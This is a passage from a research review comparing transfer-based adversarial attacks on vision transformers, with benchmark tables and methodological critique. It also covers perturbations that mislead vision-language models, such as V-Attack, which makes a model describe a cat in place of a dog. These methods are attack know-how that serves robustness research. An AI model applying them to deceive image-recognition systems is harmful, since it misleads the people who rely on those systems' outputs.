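With random blocks, FPR keeps its lead only on DeiT-B. On ViT-B it falls well below the 79.0% that token averaging reached alone, so reweighting the wrong blocks makes the attack worse. The earlier attacks ran with their default settings, while FPR's blocks and three other settings were chosen for each surrogate, so some of its advantage may come from tuning.

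The chosen blocks might still indicate which depths matter. Ren and colleagues removed the five ViT-B blocks from the set one at a time. Removing block 1 caused the largest drop, 4.1 points on convolutional networks and 2.8 on transformers. Removing block 0 or 11 caused drops of 1.3 to 2.0 points, and removing block 4 or 9 caused drops of at most 0.3. On DeiT-B, too, the largest drops came from removing either of the first two blocks.

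The attack gained most from disturbing attention near the input, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only deep attention is specific to the surrogate. But the chosen blocks are spread out partly because Ren and colleagues recommend starting at block 0, reweighting every three to five blocks and then trying neighbouring blocks. Comparing five early, five middle and five late blocks would test the effect of depth more directly.

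FPR's advantage narrows against a robust target, as ATT's did. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, adversarial images made on ViT-B succeeded 50.7% of the time with FPR, 49.7% with token gradient regularisation (TGR) and 43.9% with MIM. Ren and colleagues also attacked two commercial image-recognition services, where FPR succeeded 86% and 80% of the time and TGR succeeded 78% of the time on both. This test used only 50 images, so each rate has a standard error of 5 to 6 points.

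### Randomising a redundant network

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, extended the idea from attention maps to most parts of the transformer. They first confirmed that ViT can lose up to half of its patch tokens or attention weights with little effect on accuracy, and tolerates losing 30% to 50% of its attention heads or MLP neurons. They then tested several ways of using this redundancy in an attack, adding each to MIM. The tests used 1,000 images, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and seven other models as targets.

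Liu and colleagues randomly masked a share of the attention scores. The attack remained about as successful on the surrogate until the share passed 0.4, then weakened. Success on other models rose and then fell as the share grew, peaking at a different share for each target. They conclude that moderate sparsity focuses the attack on fewer, more transferable features.

The printed formula does not make attention sparse, however. It sets the masked scores to zero before the softmax, and a token with a score of zero still receives weight. For example, three tokens with scores of 3, 0 and −3 have weights of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. Masking the third score raises that token's weight to 0.045. To remove the token, the mask would have to set its score to minus infinity. Masking every score would make the attention uniform, so if the code follows the formula, the operation flattens attention instead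 of concentrating it. The gain would then resemble that of Ren and colleagues' reweighting, which also flattens many rows.

Another test shuffles attention patterns between heads, so that in randomly selected layers some heads mix their own values using other heads' attention weights. More shuffling generally improved transfer, although shuffling all heads in half of the layers was too much. This result bears on where the shared signal lies, because the shuffled heads keep their values but lose the exact match between those values and their attention. An attack that needed that match should have become weaker. Liu and colleagues infer that the heads attend to similar regions and that the attack exploits what they have in common. The random changes could also have helped by varying the surrogate from step to step, so the test does not show that the attention patterns are interchangeable.

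A third operation adds tokens from the unaltered image to every block. At a ratio of 0.3, about 59 clean tokens join the 197 adversarial ones. If attention were even, the clean tokens would supply 23% of each new token's content, and the perturbation would have to remain effective despite them. Attack success improved on most targets but levelled off or declined slightly when the ratio passed about 0.4. Averaging several copies of each MLP, each with different neurons switched off, also improved transfer as the maximum number of copies grew from one to five. Switching off 30% of the neurons worked best.

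Liu and colleagues also added trainable tokens that make the surrogate more robust before the attack. The averages below include the surrogate as a target.

| Number of added tokens | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for each image | 52.9% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| Trained once for all images | 28.5% | 21.9% | 27.0% | 50.6% | 66.4% | 69.8% |

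MIM without added tokens averaged 54.1%. The version trained once makes the attack worse with up to 100 tokens and works best with 400, but 400 tokens triple the length of the sequence the surrogate processes.

The complete attack chooses among these operations for each block, using probabilities that it adjusts as it runs to favour operations that raise the surrogate's loss. That criterion is odd for a transfer attack, since the operations that raise the surrogate's loss most need not transfer best. The study does not compare the learned choices with random ones, so the attack's success may come entirely from the operations rather than from learning which to use.

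Only some of the paper's averages include the surrogate, so the table gives averages recalculated from the individual rates without it. PGN is a general attack that looks for regions where the loss is high and flat, and it does not treat any part of a transformer specially.

| Surrogate | MIM | TGR | FPR | PGN | Complete redundancy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 47.9% | 64.2% | 61.1% | 74.9% | 85.0% |
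| PiT-B | 44.6% | 66.3% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 87.4% |
| Swin-T | 34.4% | – | – | 83.3% | 88.9% |

FPR scores below TGR in this rerun, whereas Ren and colleagues found the reverse. Four targets appear in both papers (PiT-B, Visformer-S, Swin-T and VGG-16), and MIM's rates from ViT-B on them agree to within 1.2 points. FPR's rates are 17 to 21 points lower in the rerun than in Ren and colleagues' paper, and TGR's are 5 to 8 points lower. Because the MIM baselines match so closely, the targets and images are unlikely to explain these gaps. Different attack settings are a more likely cause, as FPR is very sensitive to one of them, the choice of blocks.

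PGN beats both transformer-specific attacks by around 10 points, so like variance tuning it improves transfer a great deal without treating attention differently.

Liu and colleagues also tested their images on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL 2.5 and DeepSeek-VL, four vision-language models that pair an image encoder with a language model. Each model picked the best label from 1,000 candidates. The complete attack beat PGN by 2.2 points on average, much less than its 10-point lead on classifiers. It led by 5.5 points on Qwen and 2.6 on InternVL, so its average lead on the other two was almost zero. Most of the signal that the redundancy operations add therefore seems to transfer better among image classifiers than to the encoders of these larger systems.

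### Making the tokens alike

The attacks so far all follow the gradient of a classification loss. *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, by Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), introduces FDAP, an attack that needs no label and is designed to make the tokens in the middle of the network indistinguishable. Attention averages over tokens, so repeating it tends to smooth away their differences. The tokens of deep transformers can therefore become increasingly similar, and FDAP speeds up this process.

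For a matrix $z$ whose rows are the $n$ tokens of one layer, with average token $z_0$, the diversity is

$$r(z) = \left\|z - \mathbf{1}z_0^{T}\right\|_F$$

Diversity is the square root of the summed squared differences between the token values and their average. Three tokens with values of 1, 2 and 6 average 3, so their diversity is $\sqrt{4+1+9} \approx 3.7$. If the attack moves them to 2, 3 and 4, the diversity falls to 1.4. FDAP changes the pixels to reduce diversity across several layers at once.

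Gao and colleagues measure the diversity after each block's second normalisation, which comes between the attention module and the MLP. They argue that the MLP's output is a poor place to attack because it only adds to the main stream of tokens, and that unnormalised tokens do not have the distribution the model expects. They do not mention another advantage, which is that normalisation fixes the scale of each token, so the attack has to make the tokens' contents similar and cannot lower the diversity just by shrinking every token.

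FDAP's choice of layers is based on a comparison of features across all layers of a DeiT model on 50 clean images. The layers formed three groups, with similar features within each group. The early group seemed too uninformative and the late group too specific to the model, so FDAP attacks layers 5 to 9 in most transformers. The choice was less consistent in other models. In CaiT, the second group began only at layer 17, and FDAP attacks layers 17 to 20. In ViT-L, the second group seemed too model-specific, so FDAP attacks layers 5 to 12 instead. The paper does not compare success rates for different modules or depths, so its results show that features in the middle of a transformer can support a transferable attack, but not that they are the best ones to target.

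Gao and colleagues measured transfer to unseen models, including convolutional networks and MLP-based classifiers without attention. FDAP beat the other attacks in most cases, but Pay No Attention was often close. With ConViT-B as the surrogate, FDAP reached 64.5% on Mixer-B and Pay No Attention reached 61.8%, but Pay No Attention led on CaiT-S by 71.2% to 67.5%. With ViT-L as the surrogate, FDAP had a larger lead on Mixer-B, at 64.6% to 52.4%.

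The images also disrupted models built for other tasks. Those made on DeiT-S cut DETR's detection score from 44.0 to 14.8 and SegFormer's segmentation score from 78.6 to 30.2. Since the loss contains no class labels, the damage must come from features used for more than classification. This agrees with the self-ensemble results, which also showed useful signal before the last block.

### Comparing queries, keys and values

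FDAP uses one kind of feature, while Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared four in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*: attention weights, queries, keys and values. For each kind, they optimised a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes meant to work on every image, using 200,000 ImageNet images. The goal was to make the features of each altered image as different as possible from those of the original. They repeated this for the early, middle and late layers and for all layers together.

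The table gives the share of images for which the vision-language model's answer changed substantially when the attack targeted the middle layers.

| Feature attacked | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 88.3% | 67.5% | 80.2% |
| Queries | 35.8% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Keys | 48.0% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Values | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |

Values in the middle layers gave the highest rate on all three models, which Kim and colleagues attribute to values carrying the content that attention passes on. The lead over queries is only 1.4 points on InstructBLIP. Sampling error is small with 5,000 test images, but each rate depends on an optimised perturbation, and another run might have produced a different one. The ranking of the other components varies with the encoder, with attention weights second on LLaVA-1.5 and last on the other two models.

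Depth mattered much more on LLaVA-1.5 than on Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA-1.5, attacking the values in the middle layers succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the early layers, 36.2% for the late layers and 21.8% for all layers together. On Qwen2.5-VL, the four rates were between 88.9% and 96.0%. Kim and colleagues write that the middle layers are the most vulnerable for all four kinds of feature, but on LLaVA-1.5, attacks on queries and keys worked better in the early layers. In an earlier experiment on DINOv2, attacking the middle layers did the least damage. That experiment used a different encoder and a separate perturbation for each image, and either difference could have changed the ranking.

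In this comparison, Kim and colleagues optimised the perturbation on the same encoder they attacked, which is its main limitation as evidence about transfer. A feature peculiar to that encoder would score as well as one that many encoders share. The perturbations did work on pairs of models with different language models, such as InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, but both use the EVA-CLIP encoder. The ranking of values above queries and keys is therefore mainly evidence about how to damage a known encoder.

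In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured transfer to models with other encoders. Their attack is meant to replace one object in a model's description of an image, such as a dog with a cat, without changing the rest. It takes the value vectors from the last attention module of several CLIP encoders, which are trained to match images with captions. It finds the patches whose value vectors best match the word "dog", then changes the pixels to move those vectors away from "dog" and towards "cat". GPT-4o scores each answer 1 for a successful substitution, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none.

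Nie and colleagues chose to attack values because the output tokens of the last block mix in information from the whole image. In their examples, the similarity between the word "horse" and the best-matching patch was 0.33 with values and 0.25 with output tokens. To test this choice, they ran an otherwise identical attack on the output tokens, with the same surrogates and object-locating method. The attack on values did better on every model they evaluated, in both captioning and question answering. This is the most direct evidence that values transfer better than another feature at roughly the same depth.

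They report a related comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images. It is less clean, because the rival attack changes the output tokens of all patches instead of only those showing the object. The average captioning scores at the usual pixel limit were:

| Target | All output tokens | Values at the object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.471 |
| InternVL | 0.325 | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.349 | 0.421 |

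Locating the object accounts for part of this difference. Without that step, V-Attack's score for question answering on DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

Another result from the same paper suggests how much a shared encoder can inflate an attack's success. When Nie and colleagues used only LLaVA's encoder as the surrogate, the attack scored 0.554 on LLaVA in captioning but averaged 0.313 on InternVL, DeepSeek-VL and GPT-4o. Replacing that surrogate with three other CLIP encoders raised the average on those three models to 0.588 and lowered the LLaVA score to 0.504. A feature ranking based on attacks on a known encoder, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, could therefore change on unfamiliar encoders.

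V-Attack's own comparison does not show that values are special either. A block's values are a linear function of its normalised input tokens, whereas its output tokens have also passed through its attention and MLP. Values might transfer better only because they are computed before those steps. If so, the block's input tokens, queries or keys could transfer equally well. The results of the generator-based attack on self-supervised transformers fit this possibility, since queries and keys worked better than output tokens there. An experiment could test whether values have an advantage of their own by applying the same loss to the queries, keys, values and input tokens of one layer, then testing the images on encoders not used as surrogates.

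## Shared benchmarks and sources of error in the comparisons

Nearly all the evidence on transformer attacks comes from researchers who compared their own method with rivals whose results they reran or copied. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them category by category under one protocol. Their benchmark gives a partly independent check on the published rankings.

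### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues used a ViT as the surrogate for attacks designed for transformers. The targets were three other transformers (PiT, Visformer and Swin), four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained model. Another, randomised smoothing (RS), classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to remove the perturbation before classification.

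The printed averages include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools, so the averages below leave it out.

| Attack from ViT | Other transformers | CNNs | Defended | All 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete redundancy attack | 85.8% | 84.3% | 57.7% | 73.6% |
| Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) | 75.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% | 60.9% |
| Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) | 64.2% | 73.1% | 44.5% | 59.0% |
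| Token gradient regularisation (TGR) | 68.5% | 68.9% | 44.3% | 58.6% |
| Virtual Dense Connection | 68.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% | 55.9% |
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | 59.6% | 58.3% | 37.9% | 50.1% |
| Feature diversity attack (FDAP) | 46.4% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 44.2% |

Pay No Attention, TGR and ATT rank in the same order here as in the original papers, but ATT's lead is smaller. Ming and colleagues found that the complete ATT beat TGR by 10.5 points on transformers and 11.4 points on undefended convolutional networks. Here the leads are 6.4 and 1.1 points, and the 1.1-point lead could be due to chance.

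Other results conflict with the original papers. Gao, Zhou and colleagues found that FDAP usually beat Pay No Attention, but in the benchmark FDAP trails by 13 points on transformers. Virtual Dense Connection ties with TGR on transformers and trails it by five points on convolutional networks. It also trailed in the rerun by Wang, Mo and colleagues.

The largest change concerns FPR. Ren and colleagues reported a lead of 7.4 points over TGR with ViT-B as the surrogate, and the benchmark gives a lead of 0.4. Four targets appear in both studies, assuming that the benchmark uses the same model sizes:

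| Target | TGR, Ren and colleagues | TGR, benchmark | FPR, Ren and colleagues | FPR, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiT | 63.8% | 61.3% | 73.0% | 54.6% |
| Visformer | 69.9% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 66.9% |
| Swin | 81.1% | 75.1% | 88.5% | 71.0% |
| VGG-16 | 79.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 83.6% |

TGR's rates change by at most six points, while FPR's fall by 11 to 18 points on the transformers. Liu and colleagues also found that FPR scored below TGR when they reran both.

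The redundancy attack ranks first with an average of 85.0% over the seven undefended targets, exactly the figure Liu and colleagues reported for their own attack. The two figures are probably one measurement, or two runs of the same code on the same images, so the ranking is not fully independent of their result.

Some of the benchmark's written claims also don't match its numbers. Wang and colleagues list Naseer and colleagues' self-ensemble among the designs that transfer well between transformers, yet it fooled PiT only 41.5% of the time and Visformer 51.1%. They used a separately trained surrogate for it, which may explain the low rates. They also praise the ATA attack, which perturbs the regions and embeddings that matter to the surrogate's attention. It fooled the ViT surrogate 99.9% of the time and VGG-16 87.0%, but PiT, Visformer and Swin only 8% to 16%. Either ATA relies on signal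 that other transformers do not share, or something went wrong in the rerun.

The benchmark has two gaps. It has no result for the momentum attack, MIM, from the ViT surrogate, so it ranks the edits without showing how much any of them gained over an unedited gradient. It also uses only one ordinary transformer surrogate, and the ranking depends on that choice. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, TGR's lead over Pay No Attention with PatchOut was 20.1 points from CaiT-S, 8.1 from ViT-B and 1.7 from PiT-T. Zhang, Huang and colleagues' 2023 results for TGR showed nearly the reverse pattern, with the largest lead from PiT-B and the smallest from CaiT-S/24. PatchOut and the smaller PiT may account for some of the difference, but a claim about attention modules in general needs evidence from more than one surrogate.

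### Advice on fair comparison

Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based attacks did worse than variance tuning, which dates from 2021. They attribute this to weak or missing baselines and recommend comparing attacks mainly within a category, then testing how well attacks from different categories combine. The combination tests matter more for finding which components carry transferable signal. Comparing transformer-specific attacks with each other can show that one edit beats another, but the edit has to be combined with a general attack to show whether it removes anything the general attack would leave in place.

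They also advise researchers to save adversarial images in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing them. Many studies instead test the floating-point numbers the attack produces, which these formats cannot store. Saving as PNG rounds each pixel value by at most half a level, while the attack may change it by up to 16 levels, so PNG should have little effect on the results. JPG could have a larger effect because its compression discards fine detail.

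Two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may have attacked different networks, because the standard software library for ResNets now offers weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which are somewhat harder to fool. Many recent attacks also average the gradient over several copies of the image at every step. An attack that uses 20 copies needs about 20 times the computation of Pay No Attention or TGR, which use one. Wang and colleagues want papers to report how much computation an attack uses.

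### Settings chosen on the test targets

If researchers choose an attack's settings by its success on certain target models, then report its success on those same models, they will overstate how well it transfers to other models. Both ATT and FPR appear to have this problem.

The best points on Ming and colleagues' depth curves match their main results, so they apparently chose ATT's truncation depth without holding out any target models. The resulting bias is probably small, since the curves are nearly flat.

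FPR has more to tune, because Ren and colleagues chose its blocks and three other settings for each surrogate. For ViT-B, they compared sets of blocks by success rate, and the set they chose reached 84.7% on transformers and 83.8% on convolutional networks. These figures exactly match the averages in the main results, so they compared the sets on the same target models they used for those results.

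Different ViT weights or attack settings are likelier causes of FPR's worse results in the benchmark than overfitting to the targets, which does not fit the results. An attack tuned to particular targets should keep its lead on those targets and lose it on new ones. FPR fell behind TGR on the three transformers that both studies share, and it beat TGR on two of the three convolutional networks that were new. If the best blocks for one set of ViT weights are poor for another, they are weak evidence of which depths matter in vision transformers.

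Ren and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by restricting TGR to the five blocks they had chosen for FPR. This lowered TGR's success rate from 77.6% to 65.6% on transformers and from 76.2% to 60.7% on convolutional networks. But using blocks that suit FPR is not equivalent to tuning TGR. A better design would give every attack the same number of tuning trials on one group of targets and report results on another.

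### Copied baselines

Ming and colleagues' MIM results exactly match those in the 2023 TGR paper. MIM is deterministic, so running the same code on the same images could explain the match. But Ming and colleagues may well have copied the results for MIM and several other baselines from the TGR paper, in which case any error in those results would carry over into their paper.

The averages in the TGR ablation are inflated because they count the surrogate as a target, and the same is probably true of other averages in that paper. Comparing TGR's inflated 73.6% with ATT's black-box average of 77.4% gives ATT a lead of 3.8 points, when the real lead is 7.6. Recalculating the averages from the rates on individual targets, excluding the surrogate, avoids the problem.

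### The age of the defended targets

The three defended networks in the usual protocol are Inception models from 2018. On these, ATT without patch dropping beat TGR by 6.7 points with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. In the benchmark, the newer and more varied defences almost erase that lead:

| Attack from ViT | Adversarial training | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | 42.9% | 37.2% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 25.4% |
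| TGR | 45.4% | 47.1% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| ATT | 45.2% | 49.7% | 36.1% | 60.7% | 33.4% |
| FPR | 46.4% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 63.0% | 30.9% |
| Complete redundancy attack | 44.5% | 70.7% | 40.8% | 75.2% | 57.4% |

The success rates against adversarial training and randomised smoothing exaggerate the power of these attacks. The plain iterative attack from ResNet-50, one of the weakest in the benchmark, still scores 39.7% and 26.2% against them, respectively. Any wrong answer counts as a success, so the defended models would probably get many of these images wrong without an attack. Against the adversarially trained model, the best of the five transformer attacks scores less than seven percentage points higher than the plain attack.

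DiffPure, from 2022, is the most recent of the five defences. It adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the perturbation. The redundancy attack beats ATT by 24 points against DiffPure but does no better than ATT against adversarial training. An average over "defended" targets hides such differences, and a different mix of defences could change the attacks' ranking.

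Some defences barely reduce attack success. Ren and colleagues tested JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which stores each pixel with fewer possible values, on all 13 of their models. Without a defence, FPR attacks generated on ViT-B succeeded 85.4% of the time across these models, including the surrogate. The rate was 84.5% with JPEG compression and 88.4% with bit-depth reduction. Bit-depth reduction probably raised the rate because coarser images are harder to classify even without an attack. The small effect of JPEG compression suggests that saving images in that format would not have changed this comparison much, at least at the compression level they used.

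None of these results shows how an edit to the transformer's gradient fares against a defence from 2025 or 2026.

### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

An attacker can also improve transfer by choosing a surrogate with different weights. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. They trained 36 robust models, limiting the adversarial change to each pixel value to 2 out of 255. They then tested transfer from four small surrogates to eight larger targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version.

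The adversarial images came from a momentum attack that averages gradients over 20 versions of the picture, from nearly black to full brightness, and allows changes of up to 16. Transfer was measured by the target's accuracy on 2,000 adversarial images, so a lower number means better transfer. Robust surrogates cut the accuracy of ordinary targets to 26.6% on average, compared with 32.9% for ordinary surrogates. The gap was much wider on robust targets, where accuracy was 13.2% with robust surrogates and 48.1% with ordinary ones.

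The results for the transformer surrogate, ViT-Tiny, are less uniform:

| Target | Accuracy, ordinary ViT-Tiny as surrogate | Accuracy, robust ViT-Tiny as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary CNNs | 41.1% | 34.3% |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | 33.9% | 39.5% |
| Seven robust CNNs | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| Robust ViT-B/16 | 48.3% | 6.9% |

The robust surrogate transfers better to every target except the ordinary ViT-B/16, its closest relative among the ordinary targets. Likewise, among convolutional models, attacks from the ordinary DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 did more damage to the larger ordinary models in their own families than attacks from their robust versions did. Some adversarial signal therefore seems to be shared within a family of ordinary models but not far beyond it, which a simple division into shared and surrogate-specific signal leaves out.

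Awad and colleagues explain the better transfer with maps of the pixels that influence each model. In their example, an ordinary DenseNet relies on an ostrich's feathers and the background, while the robust one relies on its head, body and legs. The explanation is plausible, but a few maps are not enough to establish it. Adversarial training is also not the only difference between the two groups of models, because they downloaded the ordinary models but trained the robust ones themselves, with their own settings.

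On ordinary convolutional targets, the robust ViT-Tiny gains 6.8 points. Ming and colleagues gained 8.5 points by closing the attention-weight route of ViT-B/16, but some of their convolutional targets were defended. The attacks and models also differ, so the comparison shows only that the two effects are similar in size. On robust convolutional targets, the surrogate's training matters far more, adding 25.6 points. FPR gained only 6.8 points over MIM on Ren and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50.

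Adversarial training changes a transformer's weights but not its architecture. The amount of surrogate-specific signal in an attention module may therefore depend on how the surrogate was trained, as well as on the softmax or the module's position. Running Pay No Attention on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same transformer would test this. If blocking the gradient through attention improved transfer only on the ordinary version, the surrogate-specific signal would be a result of training.

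### Flat regions of the loss

Another line of work tries to find adversarial images in flat regions, where the surrogate's loss stays high even if the image changes a little. The decision boundary of another model is unlikely to lie in exactly the same place, so an image with some room around it should transfer better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, combine two measures of flatness around an adversarial image $x'$, both taken over nearby images $x''$ within a radius ξ:

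$$R_0 = \max_{x''}\big[J(x') - J(x'')\big], \qquad R_1 = \xi\,\max_{x''}\|\nabla J(x'')\|_2$$

The first measure of flatness is the largest drop in the loss nearby, and the second depends on the steepest slope nearby. The researchers argue that attacks using only one measure can settle in regions that look flat but have sharp changes close by.

Their attack draws 20 random points around the image at each step. From each point it takes small steps to three more, in directions that should lower the loss or steepen its slope, and computes the gradient at all four. The update adds these gradients to a flatness term:

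$$g_0+g_1+g_2+g_3+\lambda\big[\beta(g_1-g_0)+(1-\beta)(g_3-g_2)\big]$$

With the published settings (λ ≈ 0.0032, β = 0.5), the flatness term changes each gradient's weight by less than 0.2%, so the attack almost exactly averages the gradients at nearby points. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, averaging over the 20 random points alone fooled ViT-B/16 46.0% of the time, and adding the extra points raised this to 54.3%. Drawing more than about 13 random points helped only slightly against ordinary targets, so the gain probably comes more from where the extra points lie than from their number.

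Zhang and colleagues also made adversarial images on two transformers and tested them on networks without attention. The table compares their attack with PGN, an earlier flatness method, and GI-MI, which runs MIM from a better starting momentum.

| Surrogate | Targets | GI-MI | PGN | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Four ordinary CNNs | 75.0% | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Four adversarially trained CNNs | 50.6% | 69.9% | 75.0% |
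| Swin-T | Four ordinary CNNs | 61.8% | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| Swin-T | Four adversarially trained CNNs | 28.1% | 72.4% | 73.8% |

Their tables for these surrogates include neither plain MIM nor any attack that edits a transformer's gradient. The baseline is also much higher than in the usual protocol, where MIM from ViT-B/16 fooled undefended convolutional networks 29.0% of the time. The rates are therefore not comparable with those of TGR or ATT.

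PGN allows an indirect comparison with TGR, which it beat by 10.7 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments with ViT-B/16 as the source model, though PGN needs much more computation. The new attack needs even more, computing 80 gradients per step, or 800 in total, compared with a total of ten for MIM or TGR.

The benchmark allows a broader comparison, but only with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. All of these attacks face the same targets:

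| Attack from ResNet-50 | What it changes | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | Nothing further | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Skip Gradient Method | Damps residual branches | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| Backward Propagation Attack | Restores gradient that non-linear layers block | 58.0% | 51.9% |
| PGN | Seeks flat regions | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| Distribution Relevant Attack | Fine-tunes the surrogate | 82.0% | 82.3% |

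Fine-tuning the surrogate adds 59 points on transformer targets, and seeking flat regions adds 44. Both gains are larger than those of the two gradient edits, although the Backward Propagation Attack shows that an edit can improve transfer substantially by restoring gradient. These figures come from a convolutional surrogate, and the methods need very different amounts of computation, so the figures do not establish how the same approaches would rank with a transformer surrogate.

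Combining attacks can test whether flatness and the treatment of components improve transfer for separate reasons. Ren and colleagues combined FPR with Gradient Relevance Attack, which corrects the gradient using nearby images. Without FPR, Gradient Relevance Attack reduced MIM's failure rate on other transformers from 48.4% to 26.4%, a drop of nearly half. Added to FPR, it reduced the rate from 15.3% to 13.9%, a drop of less than a tenth. The two methods therefore appear to fix largely the same problem.
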